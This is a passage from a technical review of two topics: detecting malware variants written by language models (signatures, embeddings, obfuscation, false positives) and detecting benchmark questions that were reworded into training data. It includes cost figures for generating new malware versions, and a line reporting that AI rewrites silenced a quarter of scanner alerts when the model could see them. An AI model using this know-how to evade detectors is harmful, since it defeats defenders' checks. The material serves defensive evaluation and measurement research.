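Embeddings gave almost the opposite result. DBSCAN put the instructed versions of each of the three modules in a single cluster because no radius could split them into two or more. The main scripts formed two clusters. Hortea and colleagues describe this as a collapse and a future risk to defenders, because UniXcoder can't distinguish the variants.

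Small distances between versions are a problem for an analyst who wants to trace which version came from which attacker, but they help a detector, since a new version close to a known one is easy to recognise. The average distances of 0.08 to 0.11 correspond to cosine similarities of about 0.9, so one known search module would probably be enough to find most of the others. On this point the results look better for semantic matching than Hortea and colleagues suggest.

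The experiments don't show that semantic matching works. A single cluster means only that the algorithm couldn't divide the set, and harmless programs might have ended up in the same cluster. Backup software, for example, also searches folders, encrypts files and sends them to a server. Because the study included no harmless programs, it has no false positive rate for either clustering or signatures.

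### Signatures and fixed interfaces

To test signatures, Hortea and colleagues split the programs into tokens and listed every run of one to ten tokens. They left out runs that consisted only of Lua keywords, operators and standard library names, since these would match almost any Lua script. They then picked the run that occurred in the most versions, and kept adding the run that occurred in the most remaining versions until they had covered all 100.

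One signature each was enough to match every version of the sending module and the main script, at every signature length from one to ten tokens. With ten-token signatures, the encryption module required three for the plain versions and two for the instructed ones, and no other part required more than two. The signatures matched even where the surrounding code was very different. Hortea and colleagues call the variation "wide but shallow" and conclude that traditional signatures remain effective against this kind of malware.

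The matching runs came from the places where the parts connect, such as the file names of the modules, the first line of the sending function and the code that reads the program's arguments. The experiment had fixed these connections through its prompts, which specified the functions each module had to offer, the arguments the main script had to accept and the messages it had to print. Hortea and colleagues explain that the model treated the connections as fixed, but a module with a different function name would have failed its tests and never entered the sample.

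The 100% detection rate therefore mostly reflects the fact that the model followed instructions about names. It doesn't show which strings, if any, would recur in malware written to a different specification.

The signatures were also chosen after all 100 versions were available, which favored detection. Hortea and colleagues rightly call the result a detection ceiling when they define it, but they later argue that a single captured sample could yield a rule for the whole family, which they didn't test. A better test would be to choose signatures from the first few versions and count how many later ones they catch. Signatures based on the required names would probably do well in that test too, but for the same artificial reason.

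Some of the signatures might also match harmless software. The sending function is called "sync_data", which would be a natural name in a program that syncs two folders, and many ordinary scripts read five arguments. Leaving out Lua's keywords prevents the worst false alarms but doesn't show how many others remain.

### The cost of a new version

Each working plain version cost $0.41, and each working instructed version cost $0.73. Without a discount for prompt text that the model had already processed, they would have cost $0.44 and $1.16. Most programs passed every test at the first attempt (79 of the plain versions and 63 of the instructed ones).

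The cost figures seem to leave out the calls that wrote tests. The cost table lists 419 model calls for the plain versions and 447 for the instructed ones, which are exactly the numbers of calls that wrote code. Another 326 and 344 calls, respectively, wrote tests. Including them would raise the cost, but probably not enough to deter an attacker.

At about a dollar per program, an attacker could use a new version for each victim, or replace a version as soon as a scanner detects it, as one espionage group did. A hash would then catch only further copies of a file the attacker may never use again. This is the clearest result for exact matching of whole files, and it doesn't depend on how the study chose its signatures or clusters.

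### False positives on rewritten software

*Launder-Bench* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a study of ordinary software, includes the comparison with independent programs that Hortea and colleagues lack. It started from 282 real software projects. An AI coding agent, mostly using GPT-5.6-Sol, described what each project did and then rebuilt it without access to the original code. The benchmark kept only rewrites that passed tests of the original's behaviour. Some rewrites stayed in the same programming language and others used a new one.

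The detectors had to decide whether two projects had a common origin. Independent projects in the same field were the difficult negative cases because they share vocabulary and functions with the original. For each original, Hu and colleagues set the threshold at the highest similarity score the detector gave to any independent project. A rewrite counted as detected only if it scored above that threshold.

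The table shows five of the detectors. AUROC is the probability that a pair with a common origin scores higher than a pair without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | What it compares | AUROC | True positives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | Sets of tokens | 0.288 | 3.2% | 12.8% |
| TF–IDF | Weighted token frequencies | 0.493 | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| Tree-based detector | Syntax trees | 0.558 | 12.4% | 12.8% |
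| GraphCodeBERT | Embeddings | 0.591 | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| UniXcoder | Embeddings | 0.661 | 2.3% | 0.4% |

Jaccard similarity did worse than guessing, so rewrites often shared fewer tokens with their originals than independent projects did with each other. UniXcoder ranked pairs best, but at its threshold it missed almost 98% of the rewrites. The tree-based detector caught more, but it flagged unrelated pairs about as often as related ones.

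Translation into another language explains only part of this. When both projects were in Java, UniXcoder's AUROC rose to 0.834, yet it still detected only 9% of rewrites. GraphCodeBERT detected 50% but wrongly accepted 24.3% of the independent pairs. TF–IDF, which only counts tokens, detected 24%, so an embedding did not always beat a comparison of wording under a strict threshold.

Given a rewrite and 20 candidates, UniXcoder ranked the true original first in 22% of cases, compared with 5% for a random choice. But the original also scored above the threshold in only 1% of cases. In most of the other cases, at least one independent project was at least as close to the original as the rewrite was.

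In the malware study, UniXcoder placed versions of one malicious module close together, but Hu and colleagues show that it can also place independent projects close together. This makes the study's single clusters harder to interpret. The versions' high similarity may partly reflect their common purpose and the names they were required to use. In *Launder-Bench*, a median of 53% of the overlap in token frequencies between rewrites and originals came from words in the description of the required behaviour.

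However, the error rates don't apply directly to malware. Hu and colleagues study where code came from, so they treat an independent project that does the same job as a negative case. But a malware detector should flag an independently written program that steals files in the same way. Its negative cases should be harmless programs with similar functions, such as the backup software mentioned earlier. Whole projects, some in a new language, are also a harder test than short Lua modules that share an interface.

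### Matching functions in compiled programs

Karbab tested semantic matching on 40,814 real Windows programs, of which 16,694 were malware from 17 families and the rest were harmless. The reference list contains functions from programs that first appeared before June 2022, and the test programs first appeared in June 2023 or later. This gap imitates real use, where the programs being checked are newer than the list.

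The system scores each function by its nearest neighbours in the reference list. It adds up the similarities of the malicious neighbours and divides by the total for all neighbours. Suppose a function has three malicious neighbours with similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and two harmless ones at 0.7 each. Its score is 2.6/4.0, or 0.65. This is below the threshold of 0.70, so the system doesn't flag the function. The system flags the whole program if more than 15% of its functions score above the threshold.

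On the test programs, the system caught 95.8% of the malware, 97.2% of its alarms were correct, and its accuracy was 96.5%. Karbab trained two other detectors on the same data. EMBER, which uses statistics about the whole file, reached 93.2% accuracy, and ResNeXt+, which treats the file as an image, reached 91.5%. The semantic system's F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell by 1.7 points between the oldest and newest quarters of the test set, while EMBER's fell by 4.3. Neither EMBER nor ResNeXt+ uses hashes or signatures, so the experiment doesn't directly compare semantic with exact matching.

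At the chosen threshold, the system wrongly flagged 0.8% of harmless functions. If the test set has the same mix as the whole collection, the published results imply that it also wrongly flagged roughly 2% to 3% of harmless programs. That is more than one would expect if the errors were spread evenly across programs, because a harmless program with 200 functions would then have one or two wrong flags, far below the 30 or so needed for an alarm. The errors probably concentrate in certain programs that resemble malware throughout.

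If one program in 10,000 were malicious, a detector with a false positive rate of 2% would be correct in only about one alarm in 200. The 97.2% figure comes from a test set in which about two programs in five were malware.

Karbab's system makes each alarm easier to check by showing the known malicious function that matched and having a language model explain the similarity. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, checked 2,148 statements from these explanations and found no support in the code for 2.6% of them. The rate was 7.3% for statements about the code's role in an attack, the ones a reviewer would most want to rely on.

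Removing library functions discarded little malicious code by mistake. In a calibration test with 2,500 malicious functions, the chosen setting kept 99.5% of them. A looser setting that removed more library code would have lost nearly 9%.

Karbab also tested detection on differently compiled versions of the same malware, using the source code of five malware families, including Zeus, two compilers and five optimisation settings. These settings change how the compiler arranges and simplifies the instructions, but not what the program does. For each setting, the reference list contained the other four versions but not the one under test. The table gives F1 scores for three of the settings.

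| Optimisation setting | EMBER | ResNeXt+ | Karbab's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 92.0% | 96.8% |
| Moderate | 82.1% | 83.0% | 95.1% |
| Aggressive | 76.4% | 79.2% | 94.0% |

This is good evidence that embeddings can detect malware despite the changes a compiler makes. However, Karbab defines the test set for each setting as containing only malware, so the test doesn't measure false positives. It is also a much easier test than rewriting by a language model, because a compiler starts from the same source code and keeps the same algorithm, whereas Claude wrote ciphers of entirely different designs.

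A compiler also has no information about the detector, whereas a person or model rewriting code might. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (2026) reports that AI rewrites silenced 26.2% of a vulnerability scanner's alerts when the model could see the alerts, and none when it could not.

### Language models reading obfuscated code

In *Digital Camouflage*, Böke and Torka (2025) tested how well language models judge code that a compiler has made hard to read. The test material was 40 ordinary C functions, although the title refers to malware detection. Half of the functions had a security flaw. A modified compiler added branches that never run, split up blocks of instructions and replaced simple operations with longer equivalents. Three models labelled each function before and after these changes, judging it on its own without a reference list. Each model answered three times in separate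 chats, and the majority answer counted.

| Model | Flaws missed, before | Flaws missed, after | False alarms, before | False alarms, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

In Böke and Torka's experiment, the total number of flaws missed by the three models fell from 14 to 10 after obfuscation, while false alarms doubled from 21 to 42. This contradicts their claim that obfuscation made the models more likely to accept flawed functions as safe. After obfuscation, each model called about three quarters of all the functions insecure. The models seem to have treated strange-looking code as suspicious, whether or not it had a flaw.

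A detector with this tendency would still catch much of the disguised malware, but it would be hard to use because honest developers also obfuscate programs, for example to protect trade secrets. The experiment is small, and all three models are far behind those of late 2026. The models also read the obfuscated functions in the compiler's intermediate language, while the paper describes the earlier results as coming from clean C code. Part of the change could therefore come from the less familiar language rather than the obfuscation.

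False alarms were also a problem in a larger test with code that was actually malicious. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used language models to write malicious tools, small programs that an AI agent can call while it works. They tested detectors on 1,300 of these tools, on 5,727 real tools with malicious code added, and on 4,846 harmless tools. The detectors included VirusTotal, a commercial malware detection service, as well as general code analysers and scanners designed for agent tools. The detectors had high rates of both false negatives and false positives. Because the malicious code was new, they had to recognise harmful behaviour in general, which is harder than matching a rewrite to a known original.

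## Experiments with reworded benchmark questions

When test questions have leaked into a model's training data, its score depends on how many answers it has learned as well as on its ability. Suppose a model can solve 40% of new questions and has learned the answers to 30% of the test questions. It gets that 30% right, along with 40% of the remaining 70%, and scores 58%. Nobody could tell from the score alone whether the model had learned some of the answers or could solve 58% of new questions.

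In early checks for the effect of leaked test questions, some developers compared their model's scores on questions that shared text with its training data and on questions that did not. According to Ravaut and colleagues, the developers of GPT-3 and PaLM found mostly small differences, and those of GPT-4 found very little effect. But these comparisons rely on an overlap check, which can miss reworded questions. If the training data also contained reworded copies of some questions in the second group, scores on both groups are inflated, and the difference between them understates the effect of the leaks.

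In 2023, Yang and colleagues tested whether training on reworded benchmark questions inflates a model's scores, and which detectors can find such questions in training data. Much of the later work on reworded leaks builds on their study.

### Training on reworded questions

Yang and colleagues had a language model reword the test questions of three benchmarks. They trained open models from Meta on the rewordings, then tested them on the original questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The labels 7B and 13B are the models' sizes in billions of parameters.

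| Benchmark | Model | Before | After training on rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B | 14.6 | 86.7 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| MMLU | Llama 2 7B | 45.3 | 82.0 |
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 7B | 32.9 | 67.7 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |

GPT-4, a far stronger model, scored 67.0 on HumanEval. Models trained on the original test questions scored 100 on all three benchmarks, so training on reworded questions produced between half and nine tenths of the gain from training on exact copies.

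The MMLU figures are for rewordings of both the question and its answer options. When the options kept their original wording, the 13B model scored 89.9 instead of 85.9, so recognising the exact text still helped a little. Training on Chinese translations also raised the same model's score on the English test, to 80.9. Translated code had less effect. Training on C translations of HumanEval's Python problems raised the larger CodeLlama's score only from 36.0 to 48.2.

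These results come from very heavy exposure. On MMLU, the models trained on the reworded test 16 times. An accidental leak would more likely leave a few copies in a huge amount of other text, with more training afterwards. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted benchmark questions into a model's training data and found that the effect grew with the number of repetitions and faded as training continued, but was still statistically significant for questions repeated 144 times. The study repeated an experiment from *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), which used only exact copies, so it is unclear how quickly the effect of rewordings fades.

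Fewer training passes over reworded questions give smaller gains. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, trained a vision-language model on a reworded test about photographs. Three passes raised its score from 52% to 59% with one training method and to 64% with another. The model and test differ from those of Yang and colleagues, so the number of passes may not be the only reason for the smaller gains.

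Yang and colleagues also reworded whole test sets, which left no unseen questions for comparison, so their models may have learned particular answers or become better at that kind of question. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, trained models on rewordings of half a benchmark and found that scores rose on that half but stayed stable on the other half. Spiesberger and colleagues, however, also found gains on the unseen half of some benchmarks.

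### Searching, then judging

Yang and colleagues' LLM decontaminator uses an embedding search followed by a language model judge. For each test question, the search passes the judge the k training items with the highest cosine similarity. Comparing the 164 HumanEval questions with 500,000 training items would take 82 million judgements without the search, but takes 164 with k = 1. However, the method can find at most k copies of each test question, and it leaves any others in the training data.

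To compare detectors, Yang and colleagues made a set of 200 pairs for each of three MMLU subjects. In 100 pairs, one question was a rewording of the other. The other 100 pairs were random. They scored each detector by F1, which combines precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of copies that it catches). If TP is the number of copies caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of copies missed, then

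F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A perfect detector scores 1, and a detector that catches no copies scores 0 even if it raises no false alarms. On these sets, tossing a coin for each pair would give about 0.5, and flagging every pair would give 200/300, or 0.67.

| Detector | Algebra, English | Sociology, English | US history, English | Algebra, Chinese | Sociology, Chinese | US history, Chinese |
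|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gram overlap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-QA embeddings | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 | 0.179 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Multilingual embeddings | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.111 | 0.939 | 1 | 0.985 |
| LLM decontaminator | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.970 | 0.990 | 0.950 | 0.980 |

The LLM decontaminator's lowest score was 0.940, which means it caught at least 89 of the 100 rewordings. The embedding models did about as well in some columns and failed almost completely in others. The Multi-QA model couldn't match English questions with Chinese ones, as expected of a model that hasn't learned to give translations similar embeddings.

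The multilingual model's result for US history is stranger. It scored 0.111 on English rewordings and 0.985 on Chinese translations, though a rewording in the same language should be easier to match than a translation. Yang and colleagues also tested each detector on exact copies, and this model's score there implies two false alarms if it caught every copy. Assuming the same two false alarms, it would have caught 6 of the 100 English rewordings and 99 of the 100 Chinese translations. Yang and colleagues don't explain the result, but it shows how unpredictable a fixed threshold (here 0.5) can be.

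By the same calculation, the 10-gram check's score of 0.816 on exact copies in US history implies that it wrongly flagged 45 of the 100 random pairs. It wrongly flagged 16 in algebra and none in sociology.

Translation between programming languages also lowered the embedding scores. On HumanEval, embeddings from CodeLlama scored 0.903 for Python rewordings, 0.438 for C translations and 0.503 for JavaScript translations. Both translation scores are below the 0.67 that flagging everything would score. The Multi-QA model's score fell from 0.938 for Python to 0.774 for C and 0.788 for JavaScript. The LLM decontaminator scored at least 0.974 on all three.

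### How much the detection scores prove

The zeros for 10-gram overlap result largely from how Yang and colleagues selected the rewordings. They kept a rewording only if an overlap check failed to catch it, so a similar check was bound to miss the ones they kept. The experiment shows that a language model can produce such rewordings for most questions, but not how often an overlap check misses rewordings that weren't selected this way.

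Later evidence from real training data supports the same conclusion. Spiesberger and colleagues found that no single standard method removed more than 6.5% of the semantic duplicates in the Olmo 3 model's training data. This sample is still somewhat selected, because Olmo 3's developers had already removed the copies their own overlap check caught.

The mix of pairs also makes the detectors look more reliable than they would be in a real search. Half the pairs in the test were copies, but almost none are in a real search. Among the 82 million HumanEval pairs, even one false alarm per 10,000 pairs would produce 8,200 false alarms for only 164 test questions.

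The LLM decontaminator avoids most of this problem because it gives the judge only the closest candidates. But some of these candidates are similar to the test question without being copies, and the random pairs included few like that. The judge that Spiesberger and colleagues used was given such candidates and wrongly accepted a few.

The experiment also seems to have tested only the judge, since the pairs were ready-made and there was nothing to search. The score of 0.990 for Chinese algebra questions is therefore weak evidence of how well a full search would work. If the search used the Multi-QA model, most of the translations might never reach the judge.

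### Scans of public datasets

Yang and colleagues then ran the full method on widely used training data. In a 4-gigabyte sample of The Stack, a collection of public code, they found copies of 31 of the 164 HumanEval questions, or 18.9%. A sample of RedPajama, another large training set, had copies of 14 HumanEval questions. MATHInstruct, a set of mathematics problems, had copies of 769 of the 5,000 questions in the MATH benchmark. In two general-purpose sets, they found copies of only 0.5% of MMLU questions.

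CodeAlpaca is the most relevant case for AI rewriting. An OpenAI model wrote its 20,000 examples, which include matches for 21 HumanEval questions. One HumanEval problem asks for a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n, and CodeAlpaca contains the same exercise with a different description and different code. The exercise is so common that the OpenAI model may have produced it without any leak from the benchmark, but training on CodeAlpaca still gives a model practice at it.

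Yang and colleagues call all these matches rephrased samples, but some of their examples are nearly exact copies. The example from The Stack repeats a HumanEval problem word for word. Several from MATHInstruct repeat the test question and add a request to write a program. A 10-gram check would have caught these, so the totals don't show how many copies only a semantic method could find. Other examples are reworded. The MATH test set includes the question "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?", and the MATH training set includes a question about how many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11.

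Some developers now add a semantic check. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on a family of small models, describes a 5-gram check of the pre-training data and an embedding search of the fine-tuning instructions. A match from the search counts only if the item has the same meaning as the test question and asks for the same thing.

### Detecting a leak from the model's behaviour

When the training data is secret, an outsider can only test the finished model. A simple test compares its score on the original questions with its score on paraphrases, because a model that has memorised the published wording should do better on the originals.

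Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, applied this test to models whose training was known. They corrected for some paraphrases being harder than the originals even for clean models. Eight models that had trained on the original test questions scored an average of 18.7 points higher on them than on the paraphrases, and the test flagged six of these models. Another eight models that had trained on the paraphrases scored 9.1 points lower on the originals, and the test flagged none.

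The second group scored 33.4 points higher on the paraphrases than on newly written questions of the same kind, and this gap revealed the leak. New questions are therefore a better reference than paraphrases when the leaked questions may have been reworded, but someone has to write them and make sure they are equally difficult.

Xiao and Cheng also ranked 47 public models, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen1.5. The ranking on the original questions correlated at 0.997 with the ranking on paraphrases and at 0.972 with the ranking on new questions. They conclude that leaks inflate scores but rarely change which model is ahead. The 0.972 is the better evidence about reworded leaks, since the comparison with paraphrases can't detect them. Neither figure would reveal a leak that helped all the models equally. Xiao and Cheng warn that a developer who wants to hide a leak can evade tests of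 this kind.

A lower score on paraphrased questions doesn't prove that the benchmark leaked into a model's training data, because some models are sensitive to wording. *SPENCE* (2026) found that accuracy on questions about databases fell as the paraphrases moved further from the original wording, and treats this as a possible sign of contamination. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that rewording improved some answers and worsened others, which memorisation alone can't explain.

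Rewording a question so that its answer changes gives a clearer test of whether a model has memorized the answer. Lan and colleagues make the model answer at once, without writing out any reasoning, and compare its scores on the original benchmark and on reworded versions with different numbers. A model that has memorized the answer to the ducks question may reply "18" immediately. If the ducks lay 17 eggs instead, the answer is 20, and the model has to calculate it. A model that can do such sums in one step should answer both versions correctly.

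Qwen2.5-Math, whose developers say it was trained on the MATH training questions, got 49.3% of those questions right in this way. It got 43.1% right when the questions were reworded, but only 31.3% when the numbers were changed as well. On GSM1K, which was released after the model's training data ended, changing the numbers made almost no difference (23.3% and 22.2%).

Lan and colleagues also tested real reworded leaks, using the models they had trained on rewordings of half a benchmark. Their measure of confidence, which runs from 0.5 (no evidence) to 1, was close to 1 for the half that had leaked and between 0.50 and 0.64 for the other half. The measure gives the strongest evidence that a p-value could support, not the probability of a leak. A p-value of 0.05, for example, becomes 0.71.

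An older test gives the model the first 40% of a question and checks whether it can still reach the right answer. Qwen2.5-Math reached it at least once in 16 attempts for 39.8% of the GSM8K questions it had trained on, but for only 17.6% of reworded ones. Rewording clearly affects the new test less, although the method for making comparison questions works only for questions that contain numbers. Lan and colleagues also expect that it may become harder to stop closed models from reasoning before they answer.

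Park and colleagues applied the same idea to pictures, altering each image so that a different answer became correct, for example by changing the number on a speed limit sign. A clean model's score rose from 52.1% to 56.4% because the altered images were slightly easier. The model trained for three passes on the reworded test scored 63.6% on the original images but only 49.8% on the altered ones. All 12 models trained on rewordings scored lower on the altered images, but one fell by only about a point on roughly 500 questions, which could easily be chance.

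These successes come from models that researchers had heavily contaminated or whose exposure was already known. In a broader test, behavioural methods often failed even without rewording. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) applied three methods to 25 models and got the right result in 201 of 335 cases. One method gave false signs of training when two sets of questions differed in style. Another needed more text than a benchmark contains. The third often failed to distinguish the part of a dataset that a model had trained on from the part it hadn't.

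Rewording weakens the signal further. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) added four copies each of 200 questions to a small model's training data. They measured how much better the model predicted the leaked questions than unseen ones, then subtracted the same difference for a clean model, trained without the leaked questions. In units of the clean model's spread, the result was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for copies with shuffled words. The figures aren't strictly comparable because only 138 of the paraphrases passed the quality checks.

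Shihab and colleagues also give an approximate formula for the smallest leak that a test can find four times out of five, at a 5% risk of a false alarm:

smallest detectable share = 2.486 / (e × √m)

where e is the strength of the signal and m is the number of questions tested. For HumanEval's 164 questions, a signal of 1.01 gives 19% and a signal of 0.70 gives 28%. If the signals were as strong there as in the experiment, a test that found nothing could easily have missed reworded copies of a quarter of the benchmark. Even this may be optimistic, since Shihab and colleagues found that tests with few questions detected leaks less often than the formula predicts.

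## Searches of real training data for benchmark copies

When a developer publishes its training data, researchers can search it for copies of test questions instead of inferring a leak from the model's behaviour. The Allen Institute for AI published the data for Olmo 3, a family of open models, and Spiesberger and colleagues searched it for semantic duplicates of four benchmarks. Nobody had planted these duplicates, unlike the rewordings in the 2023 experiments.

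### The search through Olmo 3

A model like Olmo 3 first learns from terabytes of general text (pretraining), then from a much smaller set of prompts and answers that turn it into an assistant (post-training). Spiesberger and colleagues searched all the post-training data and a random 1% of the pretraining data, in four steps:

1. They computed an embedding for every text and every test question.
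2. For each question, in each of five datasets, they took the texts in the top 0.1% by cosine similarity. They kept either the closest 100 or a random 100 of these.
3. A language model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, graded each pair on the scale from exact to unrelated.
4. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, checked the pairs that the first judge had accepted.

They ran the full procedure on two programming benchmarks. MBPP contains short Python exercises for beginners, and CodeForces contains problems from programming contests. All the MBPP tasks and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate among their closest 100 texts. The single closest text was a semantic duplicate for 90% of the MBPP tasks and 28.4% of the CodeForces problems.

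Spiesberger and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and the judge misses some duplicates, especially subsets. The judge's 30.4% miss rate for CodeForces subsets is based on only 23 hand-labelled pairs, so the true rate could be from about 15% to 50%.

False alarms have the opposite effect, and a count of problems with "at least one duplicate" is very sensitive to them. Suppose a problem has 100 candidates and none is a real duplicate. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of candidates would report a duplicate for 63% of such problems. The hand-labelled pairs are too few to rule out a 1% error rate, and they seem to have been used to test only the first judge.

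This hardly matters for MBPP, where about 40% of the sampled candidates were duplicates. For CodeForces, where duplicates are rare, the true figure could be lower than 75.9%. The 28.4% figure for the single closest text is more reliable, because the judge has only one chance per problem to make a mistake.

The search also found that Olmo 3's post-training data contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles. The model's reported ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% in the training stage that used this data. The developers have since fixed the error. Any exact-match comparison of the training data with the benchmark would have found the copies.

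### What the standard checks removed

Spiesberger and colleagues then reproduced several published decontamination methods and ran them on the duplicates they had found. The table shows the percentage of duplicate pairs each method removed. They did not run the two code-specific methods on CodeForces, where the samples are mostly prose.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5's full pipeline | 0.78 | 0.04 |
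| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3's 13-gram overlap | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3's full pipeline | 5.83 | 0.10 |
| MinHash with a 13-gram check | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Software for finding copied code | – | 0.21 |
| UniXcoder embeddings, threshold 0.8 | – | 0.20 |
| All combined | 10.87 | 0.57 |

UniXcoder, a semantic method, removed fewer MBPP duplicates than GPT-4's plain text match. It also missed nearly all the rewritten software projects when the threshold was strict. The search that found the duplicates used embeddings too, but from a much larger model, and it passed the closest texts to a judge instead of applying a fixed threshold. An embedding check can therefore fail as badly as a text check if the model or the threshold doesn't suit the material.

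### How different a duplicate can be

The low removal rates partly reflect a broad definition. Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort 2,350 of the duplicate pairs by form, with these results in percent:

| Form of duplicate | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Almost word for word | 15.3 | 2.2 |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9 | 19.3 |
| Translated into another human or programming language | 1.9 | 8.9 |
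| The complementary problem | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| A more general task | 8.0 | 22.6 |
| A different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2 | 42.9 |

Only the top three rows contain copies, paraphrases or translations of the test question. They make up 27.1% of the CodeForces pairs and 30.4% of the MBPP pairs. If every pair the combined methods removed belonged to these rows, the methods would have caught about 40% of the restated CodeForces problems but only about 2% of the restated MBPP tasks. The text checks therefore fail on MBPP under either definition. Most of the pairs they miss on CodeForces are not restatements of the test question.

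One MBPP task is to check whether two lists share an element. Its duplicate in the training data is to list all the shared elements, a slightly harder task that includes the first. Another task is to compute the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a short function that multiplies (4/3) by π and the cube of the radius. The function is in C or a similar language, where 4/3 is integer division and gives 1, so it returns only three quarters of the true volume. The judge was right to call the two sphere tasks equivalent, but the programs would fail the trace condition for equivalent code.

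The judges' instructions were looser still. For CodeForces, the first judge had to decide whether seeing the training problem could help solve the test problem, and the second whether it gave "significant algorithmic insight" into a major part of the solution. The definition requires enough information to solve the problem, which a hint about part of it does not always provide.

Removing every duplicate in this sense would discard a lot of ordinary teaching material, since many programming courses include an exercise on filtering the even numbers from a list. Whether that is worth doing depends on what the score is meant to show. Practice on such exercises doesn't invalidate a test of whether a model can write basic Python, but it weakens a claim that the model can solve unfamiliar problems.

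### Whether the duplicates raise scores

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how duplicates affect scores by training Olmo 3 on duplicates of half a benchmark and testing it on both halves. The duplicates included worked answers written by Claude Opus 4.5.

The largest gains were on MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that a program builds from trees of facts. Each semantic duplicate had the same reasoning and culprit as the original but a new story, and some versions also changed incidental facts. Training on these duplicates raised the score from 66.0% to about 86–88% on both halves of the set, as much as training on exact copies did. Training on the closest texts that were not duplicates changed the score by less than three points.

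Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. Training on paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and training on puzzles with new categories, reordered clues and new wording lowered the score from 36.9% to about 28%. On MBPP, training on semantic duplicates raised the score from 46.4% to 55.1% on the half they came from and to 53.6% on the other half. It also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which suggests the model had learned something useful about programming.

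These models trained only on duplicates. Another experiment mixed MuSR duplicates into ordinary post-training data at a rate meant to be realistic. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the unseen half after ten passes over the data.

| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
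| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates therefore added 10 to 11 points on mysteries whose duplicates the models had not seen. The two versions of Olmo 3 scored about the same after five passes, and part of the difference after ten arose because the version without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

The "realistic" rate comes from MBPP. If 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts are duplicates, each test question has about 4 duplicates per 10,000 texts. Spiesberger and colleagues applied this rate to all 125 MuSR mysteries in one half, so duplicates made up 500 of the 10,000 training examples, or 5%. They found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo 3's real data, and only a few for the average CodeForces problem. The rate may be realistic for common exercises, but it is far too high for those two benchmarks.

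The gain on the unseen half must have come from practising on other mysteries of the same design, because the mysteries in that half had no duplicates in the training data. New mysteries from the same program wouldn't duplicate any test question, so even a perfect semantic detector would leave them in. The experiment didn't include training on such mysteries, so it can't show whether removing duplicates would have prevented the gain.

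### The cost of removing too much

A stricter check finds more copies but also deletes more legitimate training data. Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, measured both effects on sixteen public collections of mathematics problems (1.67 million items in total) and six benchmarks. Two reviewers labelled 594 pairs of training and test problems without knowing which checks had flagged them. The table gives results for the 146 pairs that Xin set aside for the final test. The embedding rules also flag anything that the wording rule flags.

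| Rule | Flagged pairs that were copies | Copies found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100% | 7% |
| Overlap in wording | 70% | 30% |
| Embeddings, threshold 0.80 | 16% | 99% |
| Embeddings, threshold 0.90 | 67% | 88% |
| Embeddings, threshold 0.95 | 82% | 63% |
| Search followed by a judge | 98% | 98% |

No embedding threshold reached 90% in both columns, but the judge easily did. The right-hand column counts only copies that at least one search returned, so the judge's 98% doesn't account for copies that every search missed. The wording rule was also unstable. In the other 448 pairs, only 18% of the pairs it flagged were copies.

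Xin also checked 80 training items against all their possible matches. With a threshold of 0.80, the embedding rule would have deleted 59 of them, but 52 of those were different problems from their matches. The rule with a judge would have deleted six, none of them clearly by mistake. Over the whole 1.67 million items, exact matching removed 82, the rule with a judge removed 1,314, and the 0.80 threshold removed 16,067.

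However, Xin counts a problem with the same story and new numbers as a different problem. If the training data has Janet's ducks laying 17 eggs instead of 16, Xin would count deleting that item as a mistake. Spiesberger and colleagues would probably call the item a duplicate. Some of the 52 mistakes would therefore be correct removals under their definition, and it is hard to interpret the error rate of an embedding threshold without knowing which definition the reviewers used.

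### What developers check in 2026

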